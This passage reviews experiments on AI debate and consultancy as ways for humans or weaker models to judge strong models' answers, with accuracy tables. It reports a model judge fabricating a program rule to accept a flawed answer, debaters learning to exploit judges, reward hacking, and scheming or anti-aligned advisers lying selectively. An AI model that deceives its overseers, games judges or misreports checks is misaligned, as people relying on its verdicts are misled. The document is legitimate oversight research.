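Kenton and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges mostly agreed with a lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. An opponent made them much better at noticing wrong answers, but also made them reject more right ones. Because most of the answers were right, judges' overall accuracy in debate was about the same as in consultancy, or lower.

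### Claims about COVID-19

Judges often begin with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and answered again. The experimenters assigned each adviser a position, and the advisers could cite relevant sources.

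Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The overall change after consultancy was small because two large changes nearly cancelled out, one when the consultant was right and the other when the consultant was wrong.

| What people heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant defending the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant defending the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
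| A debate | 63% | 70% |

If people responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own answers, consultancy would be more accurate on average than debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. But the second row would apply to a listener who consulted an anti-aligned oracle. The debate figure also depends on an opponent that really argues for the truth.

Consultants changed people's minds more often when the consultant was right. When a consultant contradicted someone's first answer, 75% of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Errors persisted most when a consultant supported someone's wrong first answer, and 81% of those people stayed wrong.

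Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the smaller advantage could be due to chance. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, but the most certain people were overconfident in both set-ups.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who knows that an AI system is usually right may start out believing its answer and then interpret everything else based on that belief.

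Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to a language model and answered again. The model's own answers were right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

| How people answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
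| Alone | 55% |
| After talking to the model | 69% |
| After reading arguments for both sides and talking to the model | 73% |
| By always accepting the model's answer | 75% |

The four-point difference between the two groups that talked to the model was not statistically significant. But people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, and showed no sign of doing worse on the others. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result resembles what Kenton and colleagues found when a debater chose the wrong answer.

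Some people caught the model's mistakes by questioning it until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a competent liar or against a model whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%. Neither scored higher than it would have by accepting GPT-4's answers. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also scored 73%.

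The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims supporting it. If so, confirming the claims in an argument that misleads by omission would also make people more confident in its conclusion.

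The same thing can happen when nobody shows the judge an answer. A judge asked to check whether a powerful model is safe may guess that the model would call itself safe, and be inclined to believe that claim.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that deliberately included people who began with false beliefs. The experiment covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person then judged a more specific question before and after seeing one debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied all the arguments.

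Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates. After consultancies it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 16-point rise after debates is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two answers scores 50%, and a group that starts at 41.3% can improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. The groups were also small enough that the gap between the two final scores could be due to chance.

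Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results further.

The researchers also tested language models as judges. The table shows six that they tested without giving them any beliefs in advance.

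| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, by far the smallest of these models, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also did significantly worse after a consultancy, falling from 84% to 77%. These models answered most questions correctly before hearing any argument, so they had more correct answers to lose than the human judges did. A debate gives the wrong answer as much space as the right one, and a judge that can't tell which case is better may abandon a correct answer.

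In the GPT-4o-era results from Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, people and model judges were about equally accurate after debates, at 70.1% and 69.8%. Models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

### The answer alone

Elasky and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a direct test of verdicts against arguments. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge saw one of four things:

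- the answer alone
- the answer with the proposer's argument for it
- the answer with one assessment by a critic, which was free to agree or disagree
- a full debate between the proposer and the critic.

The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem, and nobody had to defend an answer they had not chosen.

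In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of all questions on which the judge accepted a wrong answer, and the second is the share on which it rejected a right one.

| Adviser and judge | Task | Answer alone | With the proposer's argument | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3%, 10.8% | 18.3%, 0.8% | 9.2%, 0% | 8.3%, 0% |
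| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0%, 21.0% | 27.7%, 2.5% | 19.2%, 0.8% | 18.5%, 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 17.0%, 4.7% | 16.0%, 3.5% | 7.9%, 3.4% | 8.7%, 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 13.0%, 3.7% | 13.5%, 4.6% | 14.9%, 3.2% | 13.5%, 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 11.3%, 13.8% | 13.3%, 10.3% | 11.1%, 11.4% | 14.9%, 7.5% |

On the puzzles, reading the proposer's argument led the judges to accept almost every right answer, but also more of the wrong ones. Opus 4.6 got about 47 of 119 puzzles wrong. Opus 4.5 accepted 19 of those wrong answers without the argument and 33 with it. For Gemini, the number rose from 16 to 22 out of about 45, a difference that could be due to chance.

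The argument still reduced the total number of errors, so whether it was worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. By the formula in the first section, the answer alone was better for the Gemini judge only if accepting a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as accepting a right one did good. For the Opus judge, the harm had to be more than about 1.6 times the good. When the decision is dangerous, the ratio could easily be above both thresholds.

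The proposer's argument made little difference on the programs. With or without it, the judge could read the program and test it on examples, so even the "answer alone" in this experiment was much easier to check than a bare yes or no.

Debate beat consultancy for the first three pairs in the table, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The 7-point gain was for the Qwen pair with simpler instructions for the judge. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The Gemini judge also made fewer errors of both kinds after a debate than when it saw the answer alone. The Opus judge accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate than when it saw the answer alone, but rejected hardly any right ones. It would have done better without the debate only if accepting a wrong answer were about eight times as bad as rejecting a right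 one.

### When a critic helps

A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. For the three pairs that improved, the judge's verdict after one critique matched its verdict after a full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. In theory, more rounds let debate settle harder questions, but models that only restate their positions gain nothing from them.

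A second adviser who only defends an answer does not replace a critic. Elasky and colleagues had two proposers each argue for their own answer to programming problems. This made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's performance and made the smaller judge's performance worse.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and if the judge tests what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the other two.

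One problem concerned trees, networks that branch out from a single point. The program had to build a tree in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program checked only that the total was at least 3. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge made up a new test, which the program failed.

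The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A critic correctly warned that a program would give the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed the right number. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

This judge did less of its own checking when it also saw a critique. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking 67% of the time when it saw the answer alone and 16% of the time when it also saw a critique. For the smaller Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. Another language model classified the verdicts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both drops are large.

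A more capable judge benefits less from a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the score for judging the answer alone rose from 66 to 80 out of 100, but the score for judging after a debate rose only from 83 to 84. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3.

Critics also made mistakes in the debates, endorsing a wrong answer on 7% to 20% of questions and objecting to a right one on 1% to 11%. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. The two conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

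### Do stronger advisers make one-sided argument more dangerous?

Early experiments suggest that more skilled arguers make judges less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. Judges were right less often after consultancies with skilled people than with GPT-4, mainly because the people lied better, but they were right more often after debates with skilled people than with GPT-4. When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the best, judges' accuracy fell in consultancies and rose in debates. Among consultants, those defending wrong answers gained the most. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, but the effect was small.

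In all these consultancies, however, the experimenters chose which answer the consultant argued for, so a stronger consultant was more persuasive without being right more often. A stronger real adviser would probably be both more persuasive and right more often. Suppose one adviser is right 75% of the time and its listener catches half of its mistakes, while a stronger one is right 95% of the time and the listener catches only a tenth. The listener would follow wrong advice in 12.5% of consultations with the first and 4.5% with the second. The stronger adviser is safer on average if its mistakes are honest. If it is anti-aligned and chooses when to lie, its greater knowledge doesn't protect the listener, who would accept 90% of its lies, compared with 50% of the weaker adviser's.

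Current models may also be worse at lying than an anti-aligned oracle would be. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained their advisers to be honest, which may have weakened the arguments for wrong answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also suggests that models argue less persuasively for answers they don't believe.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that people could safely let even a scheming AI choose which answer to defend, as long as they train it to be as convincing as possible. This training would favour true answers only if the most convincing case is usually the one for the true answer. But in the experiments by Wen and colleagues described earlier, training for human approval made wrong answers harder to detect.

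Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with another method than with a modern model that chose its own answer. Training models through debate might change how debate compares with that method. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that used such training. In one, it reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. In the other, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

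### Questions without an answer key

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on an answer key, which can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the program alone. Faulty tests were responsible for much of this result. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, the correct list has ten dates, but the test required nine, so correct programs failed and judges who approved them were marked wrong. A later review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

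A right answer can also hide poor judgment. In a trial debate on mathematics, the proposer reached the correct number by assuming, without proof, that a certain sequence was the best possible, and the critic accepted the assumption. Scored against an answer key, the debate would count as a success, though nobody had checked the step the answer depended on.

One of the two conditions for a critic to help is that it is better than the judge, and a listener can't measure this on a question with no known answer. The listener could test both on similar questions with known answers, but the result may not carry over. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might help with research plans by exposing a hidden assumption or a flaw in an experiment, but they haven't tested this.

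Michael and colleagues note that their judges only had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. In ordinary use, the right answer may depend on the listener's aims, and an adviser could win by persuading the listener to see the question differently. A patient might ask which treatment is best, meaning the one that will let them keep working, and be talked into the one with the longest average survival.
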